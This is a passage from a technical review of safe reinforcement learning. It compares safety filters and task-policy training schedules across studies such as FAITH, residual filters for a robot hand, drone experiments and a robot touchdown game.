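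In small simulated worlds, their method's average safety over ten training runs met the required level in almost every case. When the probabilities were known, it also earned more than ProbShield, another method with a safety guarantee. In a grid world with a required safety level of 99%, for example, it earned 26.3 and was safe in 99.7% of episodes, while ProbShield earned 19.0 and was safe in 98.5%.

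The method can also handle rules that depend on the past. In the video game Seaquest, one rule required a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Goodall and Belardinelli tracked this deadline with a 31-state automaton, so that missing it became an ordinary failure state. With neural networks, the method earned higher rewards than two other safe-learning methods and kept violations low, but the proofs for small worlds apply to this version only if the learned model is accurate enough.

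### FAITH

Zhang and colleagues' FAITH separates the two objectives further during joint training, using four networks. A safety critic estimates the worst future harm after an action if the system then acts as safely as it can. A backup policy, which is used to train the critic, searches for the action with the least predicted harm. A filter corrects the actions that the task policy proposes. The task policy maximises the ordinary reward in the filtered environment, with no safety term in its objective.

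The filter learns by minimising

(size of the correction)² + λ × (predicted harm above the safe limit).

If the proposed action is safe, both terms are zero when the filter leaves it unchanged. If it is unsafe, a large λ makes the filter move it to a nearby safe action. If no action is safe, the filter leans towards the action with the least predicted harm, so the designer need not program a separate emergency mode. If the filter minimises the formula exactly, the predicted harm is at most D²/λ above the lowest achievable value, where D is the largest distance between two actions. For example, if actions range from −1 to 1 and λ is 100, the excess is at most 0.04. This bound applies to the critic's predictions, which may be wrong.

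The critic, backup policy and filter learn from a large store of past experience, including old failures, while the task policy learns only from recent runs. During some training runs, the backup policy takes over at random moments, so the store also includes states that the task policy would not have reached.

In the simplest test, the double integrator, an object moved along a line with limited acceleration. It had to stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward was highest at a distance of 2. FAITH never left the permitted region from a feasible start, and its return of −220.64 was close to the −219.37 of a controller derived from the exact solution. Of the 4,096 starts, 350 were infeasible. From these, FAITH braked immediately and tied with a single policy trained with a large penalty for the lowest average peak harm.

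FAITH was the only method without a violation on Car-Circle, a standard simulated driving task in which every start was feasible. The other methods included a simplified barrier filter and single policies trained with a penalty, Lagrange multipliers or alternating updates.

Zhang and colleagues then tested FAITH on a simulated humanoid that had to stay out of a protected region. In one task it walked at a commanded speed, and in the other it was also pushed at the start. The barrier filters in the table model the robot as a body that can change its velocity instantly, and correct only its walking command. The last column averages the deepest intrusion over the runs that every method failed.

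| Method | Walking: safe runs | Walking: return | Push: safe runs | Push: return | Push: peak harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 | 0.253 |
| Barrier filter, most cautious | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 | 0.172 |
| Barrier filter, moderate | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 | 0.165 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 | 0.153 |

In the walking task, FAITH kept 97% of the unfiltered return and failed in about 2 of 4,096 runs, compared with about 12 for the moderate barrier filter. After a push, FAITH's return was much lower because the robot gave up its balance to avoid the protected region. The differences in peak harm between the filters were small compared with the variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues also ran the same policies on a physical humanoid but did not measure its failure rate.

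### Which parts of FAITH matter

Zhang and colleagues removed or changed one part of FAITH at a time.

| Version | Double integrator: return | Double integrator: safe runs | Car-Circle: return | Car-Circle: safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −220.64 | 100% | 19.20 | 100% |
| Frozen filter, new task policy | −221.09 | 99.98% | 18.46 | 100% |
| Task policy trained without the filter | −230.45 | 97.52% | 8.96 | 98.44% |
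| No backup runs in the stored data | −221.63 | 83.87% | 18.17 | 97.66% |
| Search over sampled actions instead of the filter network | −220.65 | 100% | 18.84 | 96.88% |
| Maximum λ at a quarter | −208.23 | 0.01% | 18.98 | 95.31% |
| Maximum λ at half | −220.45 | 99.99% | 18.50 | 99.48% |
| Maximum λ doubled | −221.42 | 100% | 17.92 | 100% |

The filter needs a large enough λ. With λ at a quarter of its usual maximum, almost every run on the double integrator was unsafe. The designer therefore still has to choose a penalty weight, as in the single-policy design, but here the weight balances harm against the size of the correction. Doubling the task reward would not change that balance. Searching over 1,025 sampled actions was no better than using the filter network and was 18 times slower.

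Training the task policy without the filter more than halved the return on Car-Circle. A policy trained this way never learns how the filter will change its actions, which is a disadvantage of adding the filter last.

When Zhang and colleagues left out the backup policy's runs, average safety on the double integrator fell to 83.87% and varied widely between training runs. They suggest this happened because the critic had to evaluate actions unlike those in its data. The result complicates Li and colleagues' argument for joint training, because a safety value needs data from both the states that the task policy visits and the escape routes, which a good task policy rarely uses.

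### What the frozen filter shows about order

For the second row of the table, Zhang and colleagues took the filter from a finished FAITH run, froze it and trained a new task policy through it. On Car-Circle, no run was unsafe, and the new policy earned 18.46, compared with 19.20 for the policy trained along with the filter. The difference of about 4% is smaller than the standard deviation of the new policy's results, which was 1.39.

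A designer can therefore train a new task policy with an existing good filter, as the safety-first design requires, instead of training the two together. In this test, the reward stayed the same, so a new policy probably visited much the same states as the old one. A task that took the car to different states would be a harder test.

The filter had learned jointly with the original task policy, so the result does not show that the filter could have come first. Its data included states that the original task policy reached while optimizing the same reward. A direct test of the order would be to train a filter using only the backup policy and random exploration, freeze it, and then train a task policy.

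The double integrator is a partial test, because its safe set has an exact formula. Zhang and colleagues had this formula before any task training, and they trained a task policy through a barrier filter based on it. The policy was always safe and earned −219.40, slightly more than FAITH and only 0.03 below the exact solution. The results were much worse when they built the filter from a crude model. One setting earned −241.39 and was safe in 99.95% of runs, and another was never safe. Computing safety first worked very well when the safe set was exact. Joint training is most useful when no one can calculate the safe set and a network has to learn it from data.

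### Adding a filter to a finished policy

*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds safety last, mainly to save training time. The researchers trained a robot hand with 16 joints to move an object within its grasp to a requested position and orientation, with the wrist pointing in any direction. The objects were a knife, a wineglass, a lightbulb and a rubber duck, and dropping one counted as failure.

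The task policy's reward already included a penalty for drops. A larger penalty might have made the policy safer, but each change to the penalty would have meant retraining, which took 28 to 30 hours per object, or 42 for the wineglass. Chuang and colleagues instead froze the task policy and trained a filter in about four hours, all in simulation.

Their filter is residual, which means that it adds a correction δ to the task policy's commands instead of replacing them. Until the hand drops the object, the filter earns

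1 / (1 + w · |δ|² / 16)

at each step, where |δ|² is the sum of the squared corrections to the 16 joints. Commands range from −1 to 1. With w = 0.5, a correction of 0.2 to every joint earns 0.98 per step and a correction of 1 earns 0.67. Even a large correction is therefore worthwhile if it prevents a drop that would end the run. The filter receives w as an input, so an operator can make it more or less cautious without retraining.

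The filter does not receive the requested position as input and gets no reward for reaching it. But it cannot serve as a safety policy by itself, because it has learned only to correct another policy.

Chuang and colleagues tested the hand on a real robot with w = 0.5. Each column of the table covers 1,200 goals. One task policy located the object with a motion-capture system and the other with a camera on the wrist.

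| Measure | Motion capture, no filter | Motion capture, filter | Camera, no filter | Camera, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals reached | 95.2% | 91.5% | 71.8% | 66.7% |
| Goals reached, stricter tolerance | 75.6% | 67.2% | 38.3% | 31.8% |
| Drops | 16 | 4 | 88 | 46 |
| Average goals reached before the first drop, out of 50 | 31.8 | 42.9 | 17.8 | 26.0 |

With motion capture, the filter prevented 12 drops but the hand reached 44 fewer goals, or 3.7 fewer goals per drop prevented. The trade-off was worst for the rubber duck, with 29 goals lost for 5 drops prevented, compared with 15 goals for 7 drops across the other three objects. An operator would probably accept such a trade-off for a wineglass, but not for a rubber duck, which survives a fall. With the camera, the filter helped least with the wineglass, reducing drops only from 51 to 40. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to the difference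 between real and simulated camera images.

### Residual filters and reachability filters

Chuang and colleagues also compared their filter with two filters based on a learned safety value. Both have a critic and a fallback policy trained with the safety Bellman equation. The switching filter switches to the fallback policy when the critic predicts a failure. The smooth filter searches between the proposed action and the fallback action for the nearest one that satisfies a barrier condition. The table gives results for the rubber duck in simulation, using the smooth filter setting whose drop rate was closest to the residual filter's.

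| Filter | Goals reached | Goals that ended in a drop | Average time to first drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1% | 154 s |
| Residual | 91.3% | 4.5% | 266 s |
| Smooth reachability filter | 82.0% | 4.8% | 230 s |
| Switching reachability filter | 79.3% | 8.2% | 154 s |

The residual filter halved the drops with little reduction in the share of goals reached. Getting a similar reduction in drops with the smooth filter lowered that share by about ten percentage points. The switching filter did not delay the first drop. Chuang and colleagues observed that an object in an apparently firm grasp could slip after a barely visible change in finger motion. A reachability filter has to predict such a slip before it intervenes, whereas the residual filter constantly makes small corrections.

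The comparison does not show which approach is better in general. It covers only one object, and the filters used different learning algorithms, so some of the gap may come from how well each algorithm trained. The residual filter was also trained with the task policy that it later corrected, so its advantage may depend on being fitted to that policy's behaviour. A filter meant for arbitrary task policies cannot be fitted in this way.

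### The cost of tying a filter to one policy

Each residual filter works with one object and one task policy. For four objects and two ways of locating them, Chuang and colleagues needed eight filters. If they retrained a task policy, they might also have to retrain and retest its filter. This removes much of the safety-first design's advantage in reuse, although one filter still works for all of its task policy's goals.

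The filter was less reliable in situations outside its training. It still helped when an arm swung the hand around: the object stayed in the hand in 38 of 40 trials with the filter and 32 of 40 without it. For some lightbulb goals, however, the filter kept the bulb in the hand but stopped it from turning. On unusually hard goals, the filter did not change the number of drops, and the hand reached fewer goals with it. In longer tasks with w = 1.5, the filter reduced successes from 7 of 10 to 6 of 10 for flipping a wineglass, from 4 of 5 to 3 of 5 for screwing in a lightbulb, and from 7 of 10 to 3 of 10 for setting a duck upright. These samples are small, and the task policy had not been trained on these tasks either.

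A safety filter can work with other task policies even if it trained alongside one. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) trained a task policy and a safety policy on shared experience but gave each its own reward and store of data. The safety policy's reward contained nothing about the task. They then tested the filter on a simulated vehicle that had to drive around a forbidden zone, using four task policies that had not trained with it. The filter kept the vehicle safe in every episode with three of them, one of which acted at random, and in 98.8% of episodes with the fourth.

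This independence can reduce performance. With the filter and its original task policy, the vehicle was always safe and earned a return of 7.08, compared with 2.84 for an equally safe Lagrangian method. Without the filter, the same task policy earned 46.38 but was safe in under 2% of episodes, so much of its return came from unsafe behavior. Sue and colleagues acknowledge that an independent filter may restrict the task policy or leave the machine stuck when the task and safety conflict strongly.

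### Sharing a filter between robots

A filter that works with any task policy is still specific to one machine, because it depends on that machine's dynamics. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) tried to share a single filter between robots with different bodies. This is difficult because the same command to move a gripper ten centimetres to the left can swing one robot's elbow into an obstacle and leave another's clear of it. Their filter therefore receives the position and motion of each arm segment and the positions of nearby objects, and outputs a movement for each joint. It can handle arms with different numbers of joints.

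The researchers trained the filter on four of five simulated two-armed robots and tested it on all five, repeating this until each robot had been left out once. A planner that ignored an added obstacle proposed the movements for five tasks, such as stacking bowls. Without the filter, the robots hit the obstacle in 64.1% of episodes. The filter reduced this to 39.8% on robots in its training data and 49.8% on the robot left out. Task success fell from 32.2% to 23.7% on robots in the training data and 29.4% on the robot left out.

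The result depended on which robot was left out. Collisions fell from 66.0% to 60.4% on the Franka-Panda, the only robot with seven joints per arm instead of six, but rose from 51.6% to 56.0% on the Piper. An operator therefore could not assume that adding the shared filter to a new robot would make it safer.

Training the filters on four robots instead of one reduced the collision rate on unfamiliar robots from 54.4% to 49.8%, but raised it slightly on robots in the training data, from 37.6% to 39.8%. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that these rates remain high and that the filter offers no formal guarantee. A shared filter might be a useful starting point for a new robot's own safety policy, but a robot that still hits an obstacle in about two of every five episodes needs other protection.

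## Does separating safety from the task cost performance?

Many researchers expect a safety filter to lower the return of the task policy it filters. Oh and colleagues trace this belief to experiments in which hard safety limits interfered with learning, and to controllers that kept proposing unsafe actions and triggering corrections. Their filtered MDP theorem implies that a perfect filter does not reduce performance in the long run. Researchers disagree partly because they compare the filtered policy with different baselines.

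The right baseline for a filtered policy is the best policy that never breaks the safety limits. An unfiltered policy may get a higher return by breaking them, but any design that respects the limits gives up that extra return, whether or not it separates safety from the task. A filtered policy can fall short of the baseline because the filter blocks safe actions, because the task policy never learned to work with the filter, or because the filter makes the smallest correction now and has to make larger ones later.

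### A drone trained with and without its filter

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured how much return a policy loses when a safety filter is added only after training. Their simulated drone had five seconds to fly a figure of eight and earned up to 250 points for staying close to the path. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so no policy that respected the limits could earn all 250 points. A predictive filter that planned 20 steps ahead enforced the limits.

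A policy trained without the filter or any safety penalty earned 222.1 when tested without the filter and 200.2 when tested with it. A policy trained with the filter earned 214.1, recovering 13.9 of the 21.9 points lost. At least part of the remaining gap comes from the limits themselves.

The table compares four training methods, all tested with the filter in place. The jerkiness score measures how quickly the motor commands changed.

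| Measure | Filter added later, no penalty | Filter added later, violation penalty 0.1 | Trained with filter, correction penalty 1 | Trained with filter, correction penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 200.2 | 210.3 | 214.1 | 210.7 |
| Jerkiness | 16.4 | 4.7 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Training steps with a violation | 82.8% | 67.0% | 0.22% | 0.22% |
| Computing time per training step | 2.3 ms | 2.8 ms | 11.6 ms | 13.5 ms |

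A small penalty for violations brought the safety-last design within 2% of the best result, with standard deviations of about 14 points. In this comparison, the policies trained with the filter had two other advantages. Training penalized them for each correction and started every run in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. The researchers also tested filtering, the correction penalty and the safe starts separately, and combining all three gave the highest return.

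Tests on a real drone gave a similar result. The policy trained without a filter or penalty scored 263.5 out of a maximum of 375 points over five flights. The policy trained with a violation penalty of 1 scored 311.7 over five flights, and the best policy trained with the filter scored 316.1. A task policy seems to need some experience of the limits before it is used with the filter, but training with a simple penalty may provide most of that experience. The clearest advantage of training with the filter was that almost no violations occurred during training.

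### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem on a simulated car with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car earned reward for getting closer to a fixed target, with a bonus for reaching it, and had to avoid four pillars and a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast along the edge of a circle without crossing a wall. The policies received 72 sensor readings in the first task and 40 in the second, far too many to compute the safe set on a grid.

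The researchers therefore trained a neural safety policy and safety value for each task, and built two filters from them. The value-based filter replaced any action that was unsafe according to the learned safety value. The rollout-based filter, a form of model predictive shielding, allowed an action only if the safety policy could then bring the simulated car almost to a stop within 100 steps. An error in the learned value can cause the value-based filter to allow a crash, but not the rollout-based filter, as long as the simulation is accurate.

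Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, trained the task policies behind both filters. One baseline used SAC without a filter and ended the episode at any violation. The other was CPO, the single-policy method with a cost budget. Each method was trained five times with different random seeds, for up to 100,000 steps per run on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

The rollout-based filter allowed no violations in any run. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either baseline. CPO had the most violations on Goal, and unfiltered SAC had the most on Circle.

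On Goal, both filtered policies earned at least as much return as unfiltered SAC. CPO earned much less within the step limit, but caught up when the researchers trained it until its return levelled off. On Circle, the policy with the rollout-based filter earned the most. CPO earned almost nothing within the limit, but after longer training it reached about the same return as unfiltered SAC and the policy with the value-based filter.

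CPO's slow start is weak evidence about how much combining safety and task in one policy hurts performance, because CPO discards its data after each update while SAC reuses old data, and the CPO network had 64 units per layer instead of 256. Comparing SAC with and without a filter is fairer, and in that comparison the filter did not reduce the return on either task. The return on Circle was higher with the filter, probably because the unfiltered policy stopped improving before it reached the best achievable return. Filtering cannot have raised that maximum, since a filter only removes options.

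These results contradict the claim that filtering must reduce performance. They don't show whether the safety filter has to come first, because no policy was trained at the same time as its filter or given one only after training.

### The touchdown game

A competitive game is a harder test because an opponent can exploit excessive caution. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two four-legged robots compete on a 5.2 by 3 metre field, each trying to reach the other's end line first. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. A collision counted against whichever robot was approaching the other faster. Three of the researchers had also worked on the filtered MDP theorem.

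Training began with the safety filter. A safety policy learned to keep its robot from failing while a simulated adversary tried to make it fail, and a critic learned to predict the outcome. The task policy was then trained with the filter active. It controlled 12 leg joints and played against current and earlier versions of the policies. When the critic rated an action as unsafe, the filter searched for a nearby safe action and used the safety policy if it found none.

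Wu and colleagues compared this method with four single-policy methods: ending the episode at a violation, penalising violations, CPO and a Lagrangian method. They also tested each of the four with the same filter added after training. Each method had five training runs. The nine versions played one another, and each version played 31,200 games.

In this symmetric game, the safety-first policy won 76.5% of its games and avoided violations in 90.0%. Its Elo rating was 139, against 37 for the runner-up, which had trained with a violation penalty and received the filter later. Under the Elo formula, that 102-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of about 64% against the runner-up.

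Wu and colleagues also measured exploitability, here the share of games that a policy's strongest opponent won minus the share that opponent lost. It was 0.11 for the safety-first policy, meaning that its strongest opponent won about 56% of their games. For the other versions it ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, meaning that their strongest opponents won 77% to 88% of games. These figures cover only opponents in the tournament, and one trained specifically to beat the safety-first policy might do better.

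The researchers then tested the policies on a real robot against a human. In this asymmetric version, the attacker had to cross a line before time ran out and the defender had to prevent it. They ran ten trials of each method in each role, and ran the single-policy methods without the filter.

| Method | Attacking: touchdowns | Attacking: safe trials | Defending: attacker stopped | Defending: safe trials |
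|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety first | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Early termination | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Violation penalty | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| CPO | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Lagrangian | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

As a defender, the CPO robot was always safe but never stopped the attacker, because it just walked across the field. The safety-first robot succeeded in 14 of 20 trials and the early-termination robot in 11 of 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The safety-first robot's lead over the other three is too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

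The human reached the highest peak speeds against the safety-first robot, 2.14 metres per second when defending and 2.40 when attacking. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the safety-first robot faced the most demanding play. However, the human also has less time to speed up when a trial ends early because the robot falls, which may explain part of the difference.

### Adding the same filter after training

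The most informative comparison in the touchdown study is between the safety-first policy, which had the filter throughout, and the single-policy methods, to which the researchers added it later. The table shows how the single-policy methods performed in simulation before and after that addition.

| Training method | Symmetric game: wins | Symmetric game: safe | Asymmetric game: wins | Asymmetric game: safe |
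|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety first | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Early termination | 56.0% → 51.3% | 84.2% → 87.6% | 68.1% → 46.0% | 69.7% → 69.1% |
| Violation penalty | 52.8% → 53.5% | 75.9% → 89.2% | 51.4% → 41.6% | 68.9% → 76.6% |
| CPO | 37.6% → 40.5% | 65.3% → 84.3% | 22.3% → 30.6% | 46.9% → 71.4% |
| Lagrangian | 37.2% → 44.6% | 69.1% → 91.5% | 63.0% → 49.5% | 67.6% → 75.7% |

In the symmetric game, the filter made every method safer, by as much as 22.4 percentage points, but raised the average win rate by less than 2 points. In the asymmetric game, three of the four methods won less often with the filter. The early-termination policy's win rate fell by 22 points, and the policy became no safer.

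A violation loses the game, so a policy with fewer violations might win more. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without the filter repeatedly propose unsafe actions, and the filter's corrections interrupt their play. The safety-first policy had learned which actions the filter would allow.

The filter was the same in both cases, so excessive caution cannot explain the gap between the safety-first policy and the others. Training with the filter may have taught the safety-first policy to work with it, or may have made the policy a better player because fewer of its practice games ended in a fall. To separate these explanations, the researchers could have continued training the single-policy methods with the filter. A policy that only needed to adapt to the filter should then catch up quickly.

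The safety-first method also had an extra training stage. The researchers gave every method the same task-training schedule, but they didn't give the others additional training to match the time spent on the filter. No version learned its filter and task policy together. The study is therefore good evidence for training a task policy with its filter in place, but weaker evidence for finishing the filter first.

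### The theorem for two players

Wu and colleagues extend the filtered MDP theorem to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They prove that if both players use perfect filters and reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the actions the players carry out also form an equilibrium of the original game with both players restricted to safe policies.

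The proof is by contradiction. If a player could gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game, the player could propose the same actions in the filtered game. The filter would leave these actions unchanged, so the switch would bring the same gain. That is impossible because the players' policies are already in equilibrium in the filtered game.

The theorem doesn't cover an opponent who is willing to fail. A perfect filter would still keep the robot safe then, because it allows only actions that are safe whatever the opponent does. But the robot may lose the game by staying safe. If an opponent charges straight at the robot, the filter makes the robot step aside, and the opponent runs through the gap. A robot that stayed in place might have won, either because the opponent turned away or because the crash counted as the opponent's fault under the rules.

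The tournament included opponents without filters, so the exploitability of 0.11 is some evidence that reckless play did not easily beat the safety-first policy. That policy still committed a violation in one game in ten, so its filter was imperfect. Wu and colleagues leave open how much such a filter can add to exploitability.

### Learning speed

In most experiments, filters sped up learning, at least when researchers measured it in environment steps. A filter could instead slow learning, even if it left the final return unchanged.

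In Oh and colleagues' Circle task, the policy with the rollout-based filter learned much faster than the others. High rewards required driving fast near a wall, so the filter prevented many crashes that would have ended an episode. On Goal, the car could often reach its target without going near an obstacle, and the filter made less difference. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports faster learning and higher average reward for a drifting car. Its filter made large corrections early in training and fewer corrections later. In the touchdown game, feints and sudden turns appeared earlier in training with the filter than without it.

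Training with a separate safety filter can take fewer steps but more computing time. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that their drone passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps when it trained with filtered actions and safe starting states. But each step took about five times as long when they used all their changes, so reaching that return would have taken roughly twice as much computing time. In the more detailed simulator they used to prepare for real flights, the filter added only about 14% to the time per step, so needing fewer steps would save more time.

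Most of these comparisons also leave out the work needed to obtain the filter. Oh and colleagues' safety policy took twenty times as many training steps as a Goal task policy, so faster learning on a single simulated task would not make up for the extra training. It could on a real machine, where each step is slow and each crash is expensive.

A policy that learns quickly may also come to depend on its filter. When many unsafe proposals lead to the same safe result, an effect called action aliasing, the policy may never learn to avoid them. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), one such policy collided in 98.3% of episodes without its filter.

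### Chattering at the boundary

A filter that prevents every failure can still make a machine perform poorly. With a switching filter, the machine may judder at the edge of the safe set as control alternates between the task policy and the fallback. Engineers call this chattering.

In the drone experiment, the policy trained without the filter or a correction penalty had a jerkiness of 16.4. Training with the filter reduced this to 7.5 with a penalty of 1, and to 3.8 with a penalty of 10. The larger penalty lowered the return from 214.1 to 210.7, so the designer had to trade some performance for smoothness.

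Training with a penalty for violations but no filter also helped. With a penalty of 1, jerkiness fell to 3.2, but the return was only 199.1. On the real drone, this method had the smoothest flight and a return close to the best. Chattering is therefore a good reason to prepare a task policy for its filter, but the policy doesn't have to train with the filter in place.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also reduced chattering by changing the filter. During testing, it minimised its corrections over two steps instead of one, so it was less likely to allow an action that it would have to reverse immediately.

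### Resting points far from the goal

Filters based on control barrier functions brake gradually, which reduces chattering, but they can leave a robot stuck behind an obstacle. In *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020), a point robot that can move in any direction on a plane must reach a goal. A round obstacle of radius 1.5 is centred 3 units above the goal.

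Suppose the robot is at the top of the obstacle, 4.5 units above the goal, and its task policy proposes moving straight down, into the obstacle. The smallest correction that prevents the collision is to remove all downward motion. The policy proposed no sideways motion, so the robot stops. At the next moment the robot is in the same place and the policy proposes the same move, so the robot never moves again. Control theorists call this point an undesired equilibrium.

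Whether a small push frees the robot depends on the task policy. Suppose the push moves the robot 0.15 units to the right along the edge of the obstacle, and the task policy proposes a velocity equal to the distance to the goal in each direction, so 0.15 to the left and about 4.5 down. The filter removes the part that points into the obstacle. Because the surface slopes down to the right, the remaining velocity is about 0.3 to the right. The resting point is therefore unstable with this policy, and the robot slides around the obstacle to its goal.

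Now suppose the task policy corrects horizontal errors six times as strongly as vertical ones, as in the example by Reis and colleagues. It proposes moving 0.9 to the left instead of 0.15. After the filter's correction, the robot moves about 0.45 to the left, back towards the top. This resting point is stable and attracts robots from a whole region. In their simulation, even a robot that started well away from the obstacle, at (4, 4), failed to reach the goal.

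Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that a filter of this kind can create resting points only on the boundary of its safe set. Choosing a different barrier function for the same set doesn't move them. Under technical conditions, they show that a bounded obstacle on a plane produces an odd number of resting points, so there is at least one. Filters can also make a robot circle forever or drift away without limit.

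A designer can still make the remaining point unstable. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) tuned the task controller and some of the filter's settings while simulating the two together. In a space with five oval obstacles, the original controller had three stable resting points and one unstable. After tuning, all the remaining resting points were unstable, and the robot reached its goal from every sampled starting point.

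Other remedies change the controller's rules directly. Reis and colleagues rotate the function that guides the robot to its goal, so that it no longer pulls the robot straight into the obstacle. *Collision Avoidance for Convex Primitives via Differentiable Optimization* (2024) adds one linear constraint to the filter to make the robot circulate around the obstacle. But a robot can also circle an obstacle without getting away from it, a failure that *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (2025) calls dysfunctional circulation.

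These examples are consistent with the filtered MDP theorem. In the robot example, a safe path round the obstacle exists, and a perfect filter would allow a task policy to take it. The robot gets stuck because its task policy is a fixed rule that always heads for the goal. A policy trained with the filter would earn little reward at the resting point and could learn to propose a detour. But if the resting point is stable, small random changes in the policy's actions may not move the robot far enough to discover a detour, so training could take a long time to reach the optimal policy guaranteed by the theorem.

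A different problem can arise when the barrier function covers only part of the state. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a filter can satisfy its constraint while driving other state variables towards infinity, even if they would have stayed bounded without the filter. The paper derives conditions that prevent this. Adding limits on those variables to the failure set would also prevent it, but would require a new filter.

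### Small corrections now and large ones later

A filter that makes the smallest possible correction at each step may make a larger total correction than necessary. If engineers square each correction before adding them up, three early corrections of 1 total 3, while one late correction of 3 totals 9.

Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, trained a network to estimate the total squared correction a safety filter will still have to make from each state. Their filter compares the correction it makes now with the resulting change in that estimate, and may correct a safe action if this avoids larger corrections later. The filter must still satisfy the usual barrier condition, so an error in the estimate can waste effort but cannot cause a collision if the model of the machine is correct.

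The test of the filter used a simulated drone that had to pass two spherical obstacles, starting from 100 states not used in training. The drone reached its goal safely every time with each filter in the table.

| Filter | Average total correction | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier filter | 200.5 | 0.31 ms |
| Barrier filter with learned estimate | 101.3 | 3.31 ms |
| Predictive filter, 15 steps ahead | 83.8 | 24.97 ms |

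The learned estimate halved the total correction. In one run, the standard filter accepted the drone's first command because it was safe, and its corrections totaled 218.0. The new filter corrected that first command by 0.72 and made 93.6 of corrections in total. The best trajectory the researchers found offline required a total correction of 74.4.

This foresight requires knowing the task policy, because the size of future corrections depends on the actions that policy will propose. Autenrieb and colleagues trained the network for one fixed controller, so changing the controller would probably require retraining the network. A task policy trained with the filter can instead provide the foresight itself, by slowing down early whenever a late correction would reduce reward.

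Total correction also differs from return, because a large correction may barely affect the task while a small one at the wrong moment may ruin it. The experiment shows that the usual filter interferes more than necessary, but not how much this reduces reward.

A planner can also take safety into account when it chooses its path. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses the safety value as a constraint inside the planner. This method had about the same safety rate as a separate filter, but planning took longer.

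### What a decisive test would compare

No experiment so far changes only the order in which the safety filter and the task policy are trained. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues came close with a comparison that changed only whether the task policy's actions passed through the filter during training. But they calculated the filter from a model instead of training it, so they could not test when a learned filter should be trained. Zhang and colleagues found that a new task policy did about as well with FAITH's frozen filter as a task policy that had trained alongside the filter, but the frozen filter had already learned from another task policy.

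A decisive test would use one algorithm for the filter, one for the task policy, and the same networks, failure set and tasks throughout. It would compare three schedules:

1. Train the filter, freeze it, then train the task policy with it.
2. Train the filter and the task policy together.
3. Train the task policy, then train the filter, then let the task policy continue training with the filter in place.

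Each schedule would get the same total number of steps and the same computing time, including the work on the filter. Without the last stage of the third schedule, a poor result could occur simply because the task policy had never been trained with its filter.

The three schedules would produce different filters, because each would learn from different data. Researchers could freeze the finished filters and train a new task policy with each. If the new policies performed equally well, the order of training would not have affected how well the filters work, and any earlier difference would have come from how the original task policies trained. If the filter from joint training gave better results, that would support Li and colleagues' warning that a safety value needs data from the states the task policy visits.

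At least one task should have few enough state variables for a grid computation, so that researchers can check how many safe actions each filter blocks and how many unsafe ones it allows. Another task should change its reward halfway through but keep the same failure set. The safety-first design would probably have its greatest advantage on this second task because it could keep its filter, while a filter learned alongside the old task policy might have little data on the states the new policy visits.

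## Can the safety filter be removed after training?

A safety filter needs a model of the machine, an accurate estimate of its state and enough computing power to check every action in time. If a task policy learned from its filter which actions are safe, the designer could leave the filter out of the finished machine. Researchers have tried this, and the policies usually become much less safe when the filter is removed, unless they have had special training.

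### How filtered policies behave without their filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also flew their simulated drone with the filter switched off. For a policy trained with the filter and a correction penalty of 1, the return fell from 214.1 to 31.2. With a penalty of 10, the average return stayed at 210.7, but it varied much more between runs. Every policy broke the limits without the filter, though less often when the penalty was larger.

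Training with a filter can even leave a policy less safe than training without one. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the game Snake. Some filters only blocked dangerous moves, while others also gave the agent a negative reward for each blocked move. In most experiments, agents trained with either kind of filter ended up with less safe policies than agents trained without a filter, which had learned from their own crashes.

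*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) compares 880 agents in 88 training configurations and finds that they only sometimes became dependent on the filter. Reward design generally mattered more for safety than safe exploration did.

### Action aliasing

In the earlier barrier example, the cart may move at no more than 2 m/s when it is 2 metres from the wall. If the task policy proposes 3 m/s or 10 m/s, the filter reduces either speed to 2 m/s. If each control step lasts half a second, the cart moves 1 metre and earns the same reward in both cases. Without the filter, the cart would move 1.5 metres at 3 m/s and hit the wall at 10 m/s.

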